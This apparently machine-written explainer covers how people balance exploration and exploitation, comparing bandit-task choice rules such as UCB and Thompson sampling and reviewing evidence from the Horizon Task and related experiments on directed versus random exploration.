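# Directed and random exploration in humans, and what they suggest for artificial agents

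## What are directed and random exploration?

Directed and random exploration are two ways of handling the explore-exploit dilemma, the choice between taking the option that now looks best and trying another to learn about it. In directed exploration, people choose an option because it would give them more information. In random exploration, their choices vary at random, so they sometimes try an option that looks worse and learn something from it. Both ideas come from statistics and machine learning, where they were used in algorithms before psychologists looked for them in human choices.

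Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, give the usual example of deciding where to eat. A couple can go back to the restaurant they both love or try a new one they know nothing about. The favourite is more likely to give them a good meal tonight. But if the new place turned out to be even better, they could enjoy it for years, and they can only find out by spending an evening there. The value of that discovery depends on the horizon, which is the number of future choices in which they could use the information. A couple leaving town tomorrow would have no later chance to use it.

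### The bandit task

Researchers study the dilemma with the bandit task, in which a person or program repeatedly chooses among options and learns their payoffs only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) retells the story of a gambler at a machine with several arms, each of which pays out at random from its own distribution. The gambler doesn't know the odds. Experiments with people usually offer two to four arms, according to *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, and participants are told only to earn as much as possible.

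Two numbers describe what a player knows about an option. The estimated value, Q, is the player's best guess at the option's average payoff. The uncertainty, σ (sigma), is the standard deviation of that estimate, which gives the typical distance between the guess and the true average. Suppose a machine's individual payouts vary around their average with a standard deviation of 8 points. For a player who starts with no expectations, σ is 8 after one pull and 8/√n after n pulls, so it falls to 2 after sixteen pulls.

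Suppose the player has pulled arm A sixteen times, for an average of 60 points, and arm B once, for 55. Arm A then has an estimated value of 60 with a σ of 2, and arm B has an estimated value of 55 with a σ of 8. B looks worse by five points, but an estimate from one pull can easily be off by that much. If the player's beliefs about both averages follow bell curves, there is about a 27 percent chance that B is the better arm. The player has to decide whether to pull B again.

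### Why the best answer is usually out of reach

In principle, the player could answer the question exactly by calculating, for each arm, the total payoff to expect from now until the end of the game, and choosing the arm with the larger total. Feng, Wang and colleagues explain in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions* (2021) that this is difficult because the calculation has to average over all possible futures. Each payout that B might give would leave the player with different knowledge, which would call for a different next choice with its own range of payouts. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the number of states to plan for grows fourfold with each step, reaching more than a million after ten steps and more than a trillion after twenty.

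One famous exception is the case John Gittins solved, in which the arms are independent, an arm doesn't change while the player leaves it alone, and rewards lose a fixed fraction of their value with each step of delay. His method gives each arm a number, now known as the Gittins index. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain it as the guaranteed payoff that would leave the player indifferent between taking the guarantee and going on with the arm. Always choosing the arm with the highest index is optimal, so the player never has to plan for all the arms together. Gershman (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, reads the index as the predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, which makes curiosity about a little-known arm part of the best policy. Scully and Terenin also call the optimality theorem "rather fragile". It can fail,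 for instance, when a payout from one arm gives the player information about another.

### Five rules for choosing

People and programs therefore rely on simpler rules. Five such rules recur in research on exploration, and all five use existing estimates.

A greedy player takes the option with the highest estimated value:

choose the k with the largest Q(k)

In the example, a greedy player chooses A because 60 is more than 55, and ignores σ. Greedy choice involves no exploration, so it can settle permanently on a worse option. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms that succeed 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time. If the 70 percent arm succeeds on its first two tries, its estimate rises above the program's starting estimate of 50 percent for the untried arms. The program keeps choosing that arm, its estimate settles near 70 percent, and the better arms are never tried.

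Epsilon-greedy choice repairs this with an occasional lottery:

with probability 1 − ε, take the greedy option; with probability ε, pick any option at random

With ε (epsilon) at 0.1 and two options, epsilon-greedy chooses at random one time in ten and picks B in half of those cases, so B gets 5 percent of the choices. Fox, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration*, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) restrict the random choice to options other than the current favorite, which would give B the full 10 percent. Under either definition, this is value-free random exploration, which means occasionally choosing without regard to what is known about the options. Ignoring that knowledge is wasteful. Russo and colleagues describe three actions, two of them tried a thousand times each, with success rates of about 60 and 40 percent, and a third tried only a handful of times, with an expected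 rate of 40 percent. Epsilon-greedy explores the second and third equally often, even though the third might be the best and the second almost certainly is not.

Softmax choice grades the randomness by value:

P(k) = exp(Q(k)/τ) / [sum of exp(Q(j)/τ) over all options j]

Under softmax, the player chooses an option more often the better it looks, and so tests obviously poor options less often than decent ones. The temperature τ (tau) sets how strongly differences in estimated value affect the choice. At a temperature of 5, the five-point gap between A and B is divided by 5 to give 1, so B's share is 1/(1 + e), about 27 percent. At a temperature of 1, the share falls below 1 percent, which is close to greedy choice. At 50, it rises to 48 percent, which is close to tossing a coin. These shares don't depend on σ, so at a temperature of 5, B's share would still be 27 percent if the player had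 pulled B a thousand times.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, brings σ in as a bonus:

choose the k with the largest Q(k) + w·σ(k)

The weight w sets how much expected payout the player will give up for information. With w = 1, A scores 60 + 2 = 62 and B scores 55 + 8 = 63, so the player takes B, although its expected payout is lower. The added term w·σ is an information bonus, the extra value that a model gives an option for being less known. The bonus shrinks as the player learns more about the option. A second pull of B cuts its σ from 8 to about 5.7, so the player returns to A unless the new payout is roughly 58 points or more. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, describe the same pattern in a diner who passes over a favourite restaurant for a new one, and may return to the new one several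 times until it is clear that it is no better.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and a proposal for assigning patients in clinical trials, uses σ in another way. For every option the player draws one value at random from the range that still seems plausible, and then acts as if the drawn values were true:

draw q(k) from a bell curve with mean Q(k) and standard deviation σ(k); choose the k with the largest q(k)

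The draw is a plausible *average* for the arm, as Russo and colleagues stress, and should not be mistaken for a plausible single payout. For A the draws mostly fall between 58 and 62. For B they range widely, and sometimes B's draw comes out on top. With two options the chance of that has a simple formula:

P(B) = Φ( (Q(B) − Q(A)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

Here Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. The gap is −5 and the root is √68, about 8.2, so P(B) = Φ(−0.61), or 27 percent. This is also the chance that B is the better arm, because a player using Thompson sampling chooses each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. In the three-action case of Russo and colleagues, the shares are about 82, 0 and 18 percent, so the second action gets no further trials. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024),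 an overview of the field, presents the method as a common approximation to the exact calculation, which nobody can carry out.

### Which rules are directed and which are random

UCB is the directed rule of the five. Its bonus favours the less-known option, and a player with the same estimates makes the same choice every time. Fox and colleagues list methods that have the same effect with less computation, such as counting how often one has tried each option and favouring the least-tried ones, or starting with inflated estimates so that everything untried looks attractive. Epsilon-greedy, softmax and Thompson sampling are random rules, which explore because their choices vary by chance.

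Softmax and Thompson sampling both choose B 27 percent of the time in the example, but softmax does so only because the temperature happens to be 5. The difference between the rules is clearer when the estimated values stay at 60 and 55 and the uncertainties change. The table gives B's share of the choices in three cases.

| Rule | A: σ = 2, B: σ = 8 | A: σ = 8, B: σ = 2 | A: σ = 8, B: σ = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
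| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Softmax, τ = 5 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| UCB, w = 1 | 100% (63 against 62) | 0% (57 against 68) | 100% (69 against 68) |
| Thompson sampling | 27% | 27% | 38% |

Swapping the two uncertainties reverses the choice under UCB but doesn't change how often Thompson sampling chooses each option. Adding 6 points to both uncertainties leaves B's one-point lead under UCB unchanged but raises its share under Thompson sampling from 27 to 38 percent. UCB depends on relative uncertainty, meaning how much less is known about one option than about the other, which Tomov and colleagues write as σ(B) − σ(A). Thompson sampling depends on total uncertainty, meaning how little is known about the options taken together, which they write as √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²).

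Total uncertainty is in the denominator of the Thompson formula, so choices become more random as uncertainty grows. When both averages are well known, the draws stay close to the estimates and the option with the higher estimate is nearly always chosen. As the averages become less certain, the draws spread out, a five-point gap matters less, and the choice approaches fifty-fifty. Tomov and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant. People who have lived in a neighbourhood for years mostly go to the same one, while people who have just arrived pick almost at random and become less random as they learn. Softmax with a fixed temperature has no built-in way to reduce randomness as uncertainty falls.

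Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*, describe another difference between directed and random exploration. Only a directed rule can make an option with a lower estimated value the more likely choice. Under a random rule, the better-looking of two options is chosen at least half the time, however noisy the choice. Thompson sampling always favors the option with the higher estimate when there are two options, but not always when there are more. For example, if two options each have an estimated value of 60 and a σ of 2, and a third has a value of 59 and a σ of 8, the third is chosen about 40 percent of the time despite its lower estimate. The other two are chosen about 30 percent of the time each, because they split the draws in which the third comes out low. Wang and colleagues conclude that Thompson sampling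 is strictly a random rule only in the two-option case. An experiment with two arms therefore separates the two kinds of exploration more cleanly than one with many.

People do not follow any of these formulas exactly. Their choices vary even where UCB would always pick the same option, so Wang and colleagues add a constant amount of noise to the rule before comparing it with behaviour. Feng and colleagues use a simpler model for the Horizon Task, a bandit experiment that varies how many choices the player has left. They score each option by its average payoff so far, plus a fixed information bonus if it has been tried less than the other. They attribute the remaining variation to decision noise, the part of choice that a model treats as random. The size of the bonus measures directed exploration, and the size of the noise measures random exploration. Unlike the UCB bonus, theirs does not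 scale with σ but is a single number of points, estimated from the player's choices.

### Uncertainty, variable payoffs and danger

All of this concerns σ, the uncertainty that more samples would remove. In everyday speech, people also use "uncertain" and "risky" for two other things, and papers on exploration don't always distinguish the three.

Payoffs can vary however much one learns. In the running example, single payouts scatter by 8 points. After 64 pulls the player knows B's average to within about a point, but the next payout is as unpredictable as ever. Similarly, a regular at a restaurant with one good cook and one bad cook may know that half the dinners disappoint without knowing whether tonight's will. In their model of the brain, Wang and colleagues use separate symbols for the spread of the rewards, which settles at a fixed level, and the uncertainty of the estimate, which shrinks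 with repeated observation. Only uncertainty in the estimate gives a reason to explore, so the regular has nothing to learn from another dinner.

The labels in an experiment can blur the difference between seeking information and enjoying a gamble. Tomov and colleagues labelled their arms "safe" and "risky". A safe arm paid the same amount on every trial of a block, while a risky arm paid amounts that varied around a fixed average. One pull reveals what a safe arm pays, but learning a risky arm's average takes many pulls, so the risky arm had both more variable payoffs and a more uncertain average. A player who keeps choosing it may want the information or may simply enjoy a gamble. One way to tell is to see whether the preference fades during the game, because information becomes less valuable as the player learns and as the last trial approaches, whereas there is no reason for a taste for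 gambling to fade.

Danger depends on how bad an outcome would be, and it can come with or without uncertainty. A diner with a severe shellfish allergy is in great danger at a restaurant they know puts prawns in everything, even though they face no uncertainty. Trying an unfamiliar bakery may involve a lot of uncertainty but no danger. The "risky" arms in Tomov and colleagues' task weren't dangerous either, since the player had only points at stake. *Enhancing experimental design through Bayes factor design analysis* notes that pain researchers often use a version of the bandit task in which the bad outcome is an electric shock. Even then, the researcher has to assign the shock a number before a model can use it, and the model averages that number like any other payoff.

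That treatment is harmless for small losses but can mislead badly for large ones. For example, an arm might give 70 points on 99 pulls out of 100 and lose 500 on the other, for an average of 64.3. A player who knew this exactly and followed the greedy rule or UCB would choose it over option A every time. That is good play if only the points matter, but not if a loss of 500 ends the game or injures someone, and none of the five formulas contains a term that would register the difference. Methods for safe exploration add one, for example by limiting choice to a safe set, the options whose plausible worst outcome is still above a required minimum. These methods are needed because trying an option, the usual way to learn its reward, is a poor way to find out whether it can do lasting harm.

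## How do we know that people use both?

When someone picks the worse-looking of two options, they may want to learn about it, or their choice may have varied by chance. A single choice looks the same either way, so researchers look at many choices and check whether people lean towards the option they know less about, and whether their choices become more variable when exploring is worthwhile. An ordinary bandit task makes this difficult, because players' own choices determine what they know.

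### Why ordinary bandit tasks mix value with information

Players more often choose the options that look better, so they learn most about those. In the earlier example of sixteen pulls of arm A and one of arm B, a player choosing freely probably stayed with A because it paid well and dropped B after one disappointing payout. The arm they know less about then also looks worse, as it will for most players in most games.

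This overlap, or confound, hides people's motives. A player who stays with A may like its higher average or dislike the uncertainty about B. Someone who cares a lot about both value and information will choose much like someone who cares a little about value and not at all about information, because the bonus for B cancels part of A's lead. It is hard to distinguish these two people by fitting a statistical model to their choices.

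In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (2006), Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues looked for an information bonus and found none. They had 14 people choose among four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted from trial to trial, a design called a restless bandit. They then compared three models of the choices: epsilon-greedy, softmax, and softmax with a bonus for uncertainty. Softmax fitted much better than epsilon-greedy, so people considered estimated values when they explored. Adding the bonus did not improve the fit, and its best-fitting size was close to zero.

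Yet the players explored often. In one of the brain-imaging analyses, 1,515 of the 4,161 choices were for a machine other than the one with the highest estimated value. In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 14 players said they occasionally tried the different machines to work out which was paying best. That is a search for information, but the best-fitting model represented their exploration as noise around the estimated values.

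Badre, Doll and colleagues (2012), in *Rostrolateral prefrontal cortex and individual differences in uncertainty-driven exploration*, suggested that a bonus for uncertainty would be hard to detect in the restless bandit because the players overestimated how fast the payoffs were changing and behaved as if only the latest payout mattered. Players who think this way have little reason to keep track of how much they know about each machine, which the bonus depends on.

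Badre and colleagues used a task with stable payoffs instead. Fifteen people pressed a button to stop a clock hand during its five-second rotation, and their winnings depended on when they pressed. For eight of them, the best-fitting model included a tendency to try whichever kind of response, fast or slow, they knew less about. In those eight, relative uncertainty correlated with trial-to-trial changes in response time at 0.36 on average, compared with about zero in the other seven.

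*Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, from the same year, summed up the evidence for uncertainty-driven exploration as "mixed". Part of the disagreement may have come from what the models left out. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (2020) again used a restless four-armed bandit, played by 31 men. The model that best explained their choices included directed exploration, random exploration and perseveration, a tendency to repeat the previous choice. The machine a player has just chosen is usually one they know well, so if a model has no term for perseveration, it can look like a dislike of uncertainty and cancel out a real information bonus.

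### How the Horizon Task separates them

Better models help, but Wilson and colleagues removed the confound through the design of the experiment. In their Horizon Task, introduced in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014), the experimenters determine the player's early choices.

Participants play hundreds of short games, each with a new pair of slot machines. One machine pays 40 or 60 points on average, and the other's average is 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points higher or lower. Individual payouts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 8 points. Players know that the averages stay fixed within a game and that one machine in each game has a higher average than the other.

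In the first four trials, the player has to choose the machine that the screen indicates. In some games the player pulls one machine once and the other three times (a 1-3 game), and in others the player pulls each machine twice (a 2-2 game). The payouts stay on the screen, so players don't have to remember them. The player then makes either one free choice or six. The player knows the number from the start, because the picture of each machine has an empty space for every payout still to come.

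The experimenters decide how often the player samples each machine, regardless of what it pays, so the machine with only one pull looks better about as often as it looks worse. This makes value and information unrelated at the first free choice. The main analysis uses only that choice, because by the second one the player's own preferences have begun to make value and information related again.

Wilson and colleagues describe that choice with a logistic model, which has the same form as softmax. Each machine gets a score:

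Q(a) = R(a) + α·I(a) + B·s(a)

and the player chooses machine a over machine b with probability

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(a) − Q(b)] / d))

R(a) is the average payout the player has seen from machine a. The information bonus α (alpha) is measured in points, and the I terms give it to the less-sampled machine. I(a) − I(b) is +1 if a is the machine with one pull, −1 if b is, and 0 in a 2-2 game. The term B·s(a) allows for a habit of favouring the left or right side of the screen. The decision noise d, also in points, acts as the temperature in softmax.

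The model can estimate both the bonus and the noise because they affect choices differently. The table uses illustrative values of α and d to show how often a player with no side bias would choose the machine with one pull.

| Bonus and noise | 8 points behind | Level | 8 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0, d = 4 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| α = 8, d = 4 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| α = 0, d = 8 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
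| α = 8, d = 8 | 50% | 73% | 88% |

A bonus for the less-sampled machine makes players choose it more often at every difference in average points. On a graph of choices against that difference, the bonus shifts the whole curve sideways. Extra noise flattens the curve by bringing all the percentages closer to 50. A player with a bonus of 8 points is equally likely to choose either machine when the less-sampled one is 8 points behind, however noisy their choices are.

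### Why the number of remaining choices matters

Some people like the unknown for its own sake and others avoid it, so a positive α in one kind of game wouldn't be enough to show directed exploration. The one-choice games measure this taste directly. They end before the player can use anything they learn, so someone who still prefers the less-sampled machine must have another reason.

In a six-choice game, the same person sees the same kind of instructed trials and faces the same uncertainty, but a discovery could now improve five later choices. Researchers measure directed exploration by subtracting the person's bonus in one-choice games from their bonus in six-choice games, which cancels out their taste for the unknown if it is the same in both. They measure random exploration by the rise in d between the two games, since slips of the finger and lapses of attention also occur in one-choice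 games. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* (2017) describes the purpose of the one-choice baseline as controlling for each person's attraction or aversion to ambiguity and for their ordinary variability.

The subtraction assumes that tastes and lapses don't depend on the length of the game. This is more plausible for tastes than for lapses. A player might concentrate less on the first of six choices than on a choice that decides the whole game, which would also raise d.

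### What happened when people played it

Thirty-one Princeton students each played 320 games in the original experiment. The bonus and the noise both rose with the horizon. In the six-choice games, players chose the less-sampled machine half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower, which corresponds to a bonus of about 8 points. The bonus was larger in these longer games for 25 of the 30 players included in the analysis of individual differences, and the noise was larger for 28. The noise rose with the horizon in both 1-3 and 2-2 games, and it fell over the six free choices as the remaining horizon shortened.

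Wilson and colleagues also simulated a player who makes the best possible choices and fitted the same model to its choices. The ideal player's bonus also grew with the horizon, but it was smaller than people's, and the ideal player had no decision noise. So people overvalued information and chose more randomly than was optimal. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the noise may partly compensate for a poorly set bonus, because the correct bonus is hard to calculate and adding noise takes little computation.

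Directed exploration was harder to detect than random exploration in later samples. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, gave the task to 82 people and measured exploration by counting choices. In 2-2 games, the share of choices for the worse-looking machine rose clearly, from 29 percent with one choice left to 36 percent with six. In 1-3 games, the share for the less-sampled machine rose only from 51 to 55 percent, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twelve. Random exploration appeared in 57 of the 82 participants and directed exploration in 47, not far above half.

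*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, leaves little doubt about either effect. It pooled Horizon Task data from 1,392 participants and more than 1.27 million trials. The information bonus was larger in six-choice games, and so was decision noise, in both 1-3 and 2-2 games. The pool seems to include the participants from the original experiment, but they would make up only about 2 percent of it.

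With so many people, even a tiny effect would pass a statistical test, so the size of the effect is more informative. The test results imply that the bonus rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, measured against how much the change varied from person to person. The same calculation for the original experiment gives about 0.9, so the effect is real but probably less than half as large as it first appeared. If the changes follow a bell curve, about two people in three have a larger bonus in the long games, whereas Wilson and colleagues found five in six. The estimates for individuals are rough, so some of the remaining third may use directed exploration that the task failed to detect.

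On the pooled data, the logistic model with one set of values for everybody correctly predicted 81 percent of first free choices in the short games and 73 percent in the long ones. Some of the variation attributed to noise could be a pattern the model is too simple to capture, although Luo and colleagues found a similar gap with far more flexible neural networks.

### Measuring the effect of uncertainty directly

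In 2018 Gershman proposed another way to separate the two kinds of exploration. It lets people choose freely throughout, calculates how uncertain they should be about each option at every trial, and estimates how strongly that uncertainty affects what they do. Tomov and colleagues restate the model for a choice between two options:

P(choose 1) = Φ( w₁·V + w₂·RU + w₃·V/TU )

V is the difference in estimated value, Q(1) − Q(2). RU and TU are the relative and total uncertainty from the previous section, here σ(1) − σ(2) and √(σ(1)² + σ(2)²), and Φ again turns the sum into a probability. The weight w₁ measures how much people follow estimated value regardless of uncertainty. w₂ measures directed exploration, since a positive w₂ favours the less-known option. w₃ measures random exploration because it multiplies V/TU, so the same difference in value affects choices less when the options are poorly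 known.

Suppose option 1 has an estimated value of 2 and a σ of 3, and option 2 has an estimated value of 3 and a σ of 1. Then V is −1, RU is 2, and TU is √10, or about 3.16. With illustrative weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 1, the three terms are −0.2, +0.6 and −0.32. Their sum, about 0.08, gives option 1 a 53 percent chance of being chosen even though its estimated value is lower. Setting w₂ to zero removes directed exploration, which lowers the sum to −0.52 and the chance to 30 percent.

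We can see random exploration by itself by keeping w₂ at zero and raising the two uncertainties to 8 and 6. TU is now 10, the last term shrinks from −0.32 to −0.1, and the chance of choosing option 1 rises from 30 to 38 percent. The choice is now closer to fifty-fifty even though the difference in value is the same.

The rules from the previous section are special cases of this equation. If w₃ is zero, it describes a UCB player whose choices have a constant amount of noise. If w₁ and w₂ are zero and w₃ is 1, it is the Thompson sampling formula. If only w₁ is above zero, the player behaves almost exactly like a softmax player.

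### Testing the model with safe and risky arms

The test uses the safe and risky arms already described, which give experimenters some control over uncertainty. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration* (2018), had 116 people play 30 games of ten choices each. Each arm's average payoff came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and individual payouts from a risky arm varied around its average with a standard deviation of 4. The researchers told players that the labels S and R did not indicate which arm was better.

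The values of Q and σ come from a calculation of what an ideal learner would believe. Before any choice, every arm has a Q of 0 and a σ of 10. After each payout, the learner moves Q part of the way towards it:

new Q = Q + k·(payout − Q), where k = σ² / (σ² + payout variance)

For a risky arm's first payout, k is 100/(100 + 16), or 0.86, and σ falls from 10 to about 3.7. A second payout lowers σ to 2.7. For a safe arm, k is almost 1, so a single payout lowers σ to nearly zero.

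The four combinations of labels test the two kinds of exploration separately. When one arm is risky and the other safe, swapping the labels reverses relative uncertainty without changing total uncertainty. Directed exploration should move the choice curve sideways, towards the risky arm. When both arms are risky, total uncertainty is higher than when both are safe, but the labels don't make either arm more uncertain than the other. Random exploration should make the curve flatter when both arms are risky.

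Both effects appeared in the choices of the 116 participants. Switching the labels moved the curve without reliably changing its slope, and making both arms risky flattened the curve without reliably moving it. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras also compared versions of the model using a score that penalizes each extra term, where lower is better. The score was 13,493 with value alone, 12,874 after they added relative uncertainty, and 12,689 with all three terms. Including both kinds of exploration therefore improved the model, and relative uncertainty contributed most of the gain.

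Tomov and colleagues combined the task with brain imaging and found the same sideways movement in 31 people. The difference in slope was in the expected direction but fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Their estimates from individual trials were clearer, with all three weights reliably above zero (w₁ = 0.166, w₂ = 0.175, w₃ = 0.005). The weights aren't on a common scale, so even a very small w₃ can have a large effect. Once a player knows what two safe arms pay, TU is close to zero and V/TU is enormous. Participants with a larger w₂ or w₃ also tended to perform better. In *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration* (2023), Fan, Gershman and Phelps found sensitivity to relative uncertainty, total uncertainty and value difference across two studies with 985 people.

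This task has no equivalent of the one-choice game, so a taste for gambling could explain some of the movement towards the risky arm. But the preference fades during a game, which a taste for gambling should not do. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* used a related two-armed task with rounds of ten choices and found that the preference for the less-known arm disappeared after about five choices and then reversed.

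### Do the two methods measure the same thing?

The Horizon Task and Gershman's equation both indicate that people in general use directed and random exploration, but they define random exploration differently. At the first free choice in a 1-3 game, a player who started without expectations has a σ of 8 for the machine seen once and about 4.6 for the machine seen three times. RU is then about 3.4 and TU about 9.2, whether one choice remains or six. With fixed weights, Gershman's equation therefore predicts the same behaviour in short and long games, as do plain UCB and plain Thompson sampling. People behave differently in the two, so their weights must change with the horizon. The Horizon Task measures how much more random people become when information is more useful, with uncertainty held constant. Gershman's w₃ measures how much more random they become when they know less, so a person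 could show one effect without the other.

Directed exploration has a more similar meaning in the two methods, but individual people's scores hardly agree. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* compared three tasks: the Horizon Task, a two-armed task analysed with Gershman's model, and a restless bandit. In the first session, 236 people passed the inclusion checks, and 175 of them passed again six weeks later. Directed exploration scores in the Horizon Task correlated with those in the other two tasks at only 0.12 and 0.17. Scores in the two-armed task and the restless bandit correlated somewhat better, at 0.39, even though people on average avoided uncertain arms in the restless bandit.

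Unreliable measurement explains part of this. Between the two sessions, the reliability of directed exploration was 0.30 in the Horizon Task and 0.51 in the two-armed task, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative positions. With reliabilities that low, two tasks would be expected to correlate at only about 0.39 even if they measured exactly the same trait. Scores in the Horizon Task are especially prone to error because each is the difference between two estimates and contains the errors of both. In Gershman's model, the estimates of w₁ and w₃ had a strong negative correlation (−0.79), so the model often could not separate a general tendency to follow value from a tendency to follow it more closely when uncertainty was low.

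The version of the Horizon Task in this comparison was also weak. It had only 80 games and did not keep earlier payouts on the screen, so players had to rely on memory. Exploring was also pointless, because in the long games another pull of the less-sampled machine never changed which machine had the higher estimated value. Even with the payoffs from an earlier published experiment, such a pull changed this in only 12.5 percent of games. If players notice that the four instructed trials are usually enough to show which machine looks better, they have little reason to explore, and we can infer little from a low score about how they would behave when exploring could help.

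There is also some disagreement about what a rise in the bonus means. In this comparison, people avoided the less-sampled machine when they had one choice left and were roughly indifferent to it when they had six. Their directed exploration was a weaker avoidance of that machine, not a preference for it. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues' participants were neutral in short games, choosing the less-sampled machine 51 percent of the time, while Wilson and colleagues' participants clearly preferred it in long games. A longer horizon raised the bonus in all three experiments, but the starting point varied. Both methods support the claim that people in general use directed and random exploration, but neither is yet a good way to tell which of two people explores more.

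### Consumer choices outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, people choose for themselves from the start, and the evidence is less consistent. Eric Schulz and colleagues (2019) analysed about 1.6 million orders from an online food-delivery service. Customers seemed to direct their exploration towards uncertain options, and they used their earlier orders to judge restaurants they had not tried. A model with an information bonus would predict this for people who expect to order many more times.

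In the purchases of more than 280,000 supermarket customers over several years, the longer someone had kept buying the same product, the less likely they were to try an alternative. An information bonus predicts the opposite, at least where products change, because customers' knowledge of the alternatives goes out of date. Customers also preferred coupons for alternative products when they had only recently settled on their current one. One possible explanation is that people come to like what they choose. The number of points a slot machine gives doesn't depend on how much the player likes it, but people may enjoy a coffee or a cereal more as they get into the habit of buying it.

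Alternatively, a long run of purchases may come from customers who liked the product from the beginning. The ordinary bandit task has the same confound, because shoppers know most about the products they already prefer. Purchase records are even weaker evidence about random exploration, since a customer may switch brands because of a price cut, an empty shelf or a dinner guest, and the analyst would see only an unpredictable choice.

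## Is random exploration really random?

Random exploration is usually measured as decision noise, the variation in choices that a model doesn't explain. If the model leaves out a factor that affects choices, orderly behaviour caused by that factor counts as noise. Wang and Wilson give the example of a diner who avoids a restaurant after seeing a former partner go in. A researcher who doesn't know about the former partner would record a random departure from the diner's usual preference.

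The same thing can happen in the Horizon Task. Suppose a player always picks the machine that has given the largest single payout. In one game, machine A has paid 66 and 50 points, and machine B has paid 60 and 62. The player picks A for its 66, although B has the higher average, 61 against 58. In most other games, this rule picks the machine with the higher average. The logistic model only compares averages, so it counts the choice of A as noise, even though the player's rule involves no randomness.

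People probably follow patterns that standard models leave out. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes one in a task with four options. In the programs that best captured people's choices, the latest payout from an option replaces its old value, while the values of the other options drift towards the average of recent rewards. These programs predict that a good payout on the last turn encourages players to repeat their choice, but that good payouts further back encourage them to switch. A model that learns each value gradually would miss this pattern and treat many of the switches as noise.

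### Giving people the same game twice

Wang and Wilson tested whether choices that look random follow a hidden rule, without having to guess the rule. They changed the Horizon Task so that players unknowingly played the same game twice, several minutes apart, with the same instructed choices and payouts. Players whose first free choice depended only on what the screen showed would choose the same machine both times, whatever rule they were following. Wang and Wilson call the variability that is consistent across the two games deterministic noise, and the rest random noise.

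Eighty students took part. The main analysis left out 15 who did no better than chance, although including them did not change the main results. If a player's noise were purely deterministic, the two choices in a pair would never differ. If it were purely random, the two choices would be independent, and

P(different choices) = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the chance of choosing the machine with the lower average so far. A player who does this 30 percent of the time would make different choices in 42 percent of pairs. Wang and Wilson calculated the prediction separately for each difference in average payout and each pattern of instructed choices, because p depends on both.

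The students' choices fell between the two predictions in both short and long games. They also differed more often in long games, so at least some of the extra variability was not a fixed response to the payouts on the screen.

Wang and Wilson split the noise in the logistic model into a deterministic part, which had the same value in both games of a pair, and a part that took a new value in each game. The deterministic part made up about 14 percent of the variance, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 29 percent. The remaining 86 percent is an upper limit on true randomness, because it includes everything that could differ between the two games, such as where the players were looking, whether they were fidgeting, or what happened in the previous game.

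The 14 percent estimate for the deterministic share is probably too low. When Wang and Wilson simulated players with known amounts of noise, their method recovered the random part accurately but underestimated the standard deviation of the deterministic part by about a third. Correcting for this would raise the share to roughly a quarter.

Both parts grew with the horizon. The random part grew by more points, but both grew by a similar percentage from their size in short games.

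### Searching for patterns with neural networks

Repeating a game can't reveal habits that depend on earlier games, and it doesn't identify the rules behind the consistent choices. Luo and colleagues searched for such rules in the 169,376 games of their pooled data. They trained seven kinds of neural network, which can learn patterns nobody has specified in advance. For each game, the network received the four instructed choices and their payouts, the number of free choices, and whether the game was 1-3 or 2-2. They then tested how well each network predicted the first free choice in games it had not trained on.

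True randomness limits how accurately any model can predict players' choices. If players choose the worse-looking machine at random 27 percent of the time, no model can be right about more than 73 percent of their choices in the long run. But if a hidden rule produces the apparent noise, a flexible enough model can do better. So if hidden rules explain the extra noise in long games, neural networks should improve on the logistic model most in those games.

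The networks fit the choices better overall. Luo and colleagues used a score called pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that predicts the same probability on every trial and 1 for a model that predicts every choice with certainty. The logistic model scored 0.22, and the networks scored between 0.31 and 0.39 when given the participant's identity. At these scores, the logistic model gave the player's choice a typical probability of 58 percent, and the best network gave it 65 percent.

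The improvement was not concentrated in long games, though. The table shows the percentage of first free choices that each approach predicted correctly, averaged over the seven networks.

| Model | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, one set of values for everybody | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks, without participant identity | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Logistic, fitted to each participant | 79.9% | 73.7% |
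| Networks, with participant identity | 81.9% | 75.9% |

Without participant identity, the networks were hardly more accurate than a formula with three adjustable numbers. Adding it let them learn individual habits, which helped about equally in short and long games. They were then more accurate than the logistic model fitted to each participant, by 2.0 percentage points in short games and 2.2 in long ones. Their accuracy was still 6 points lower in long games than in short ones.

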